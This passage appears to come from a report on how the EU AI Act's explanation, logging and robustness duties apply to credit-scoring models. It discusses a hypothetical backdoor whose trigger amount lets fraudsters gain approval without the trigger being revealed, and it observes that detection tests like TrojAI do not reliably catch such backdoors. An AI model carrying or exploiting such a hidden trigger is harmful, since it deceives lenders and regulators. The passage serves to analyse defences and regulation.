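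Developers of high-risk systems have to describe in advance how a system works as a whole. Sovrano and colleagues rank partial dependence plots third for this purpose, behind SHAP and a method that combines SHAP with rules. But Hansen and Loftus showed that the averaging in these plots can hide a bias, so documentation based on them could satisfy a checklist and still conceal the bias. A regulator would learn more from approval and error rates for each group.

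### Duties that help to find poisoning and tampering

Even good explanations for individuals are nearly useless against a backdoor, because the duties to provide them mostly help people who have been harmed by a decision. With the 7,313-euro backdoor, for example, the fraudsters who use the trigger get their money and have no reason to request an explanation. Anyone else who is refused receives a faithful explanation of an ordinary refusal, which doesn't reveal the backdoor.

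The methods have a better chance of meeting the monitoring requirements. Article 26 requires operators to monitor how a high-risk system performs and to keep its logs for at least six months, though banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing governance rules under financial law. Six months is long enough to investigate a sudden run of strange approvals but too short to learn whether most borrowers repay, so a lender that deleted its logs at the first opportunity would lose the evidence it needs to attribute errors to particular inputs. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on their systems throughout the systems' lives. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this, including an optional template for developers.

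Only Article 15 deals with poisoning directly. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and ready-made components, and to inputs crafted to make a model fail. The summary in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* adds that the measures should suit the system's risks and context. The duty falls on the developer, which makes sense because the developer normally holds the training data and weights, while a bank that bought the model may have neither.

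Article 15 does not name a test that a developer must pass, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions. A precise technical standard would be difficult to write at present, because success in one round of the TrojAI programme did little to predict success in the next. A developer could run a respected test and still miss the backdoor. Regulators can more realistically require evidence about the process, such as where the training data came from, who could change them and whether the model in use has the same hash as the one that was tested. Developers of credit models and other Annex III systems do not have to meet Article 15 until 2 December 2027.
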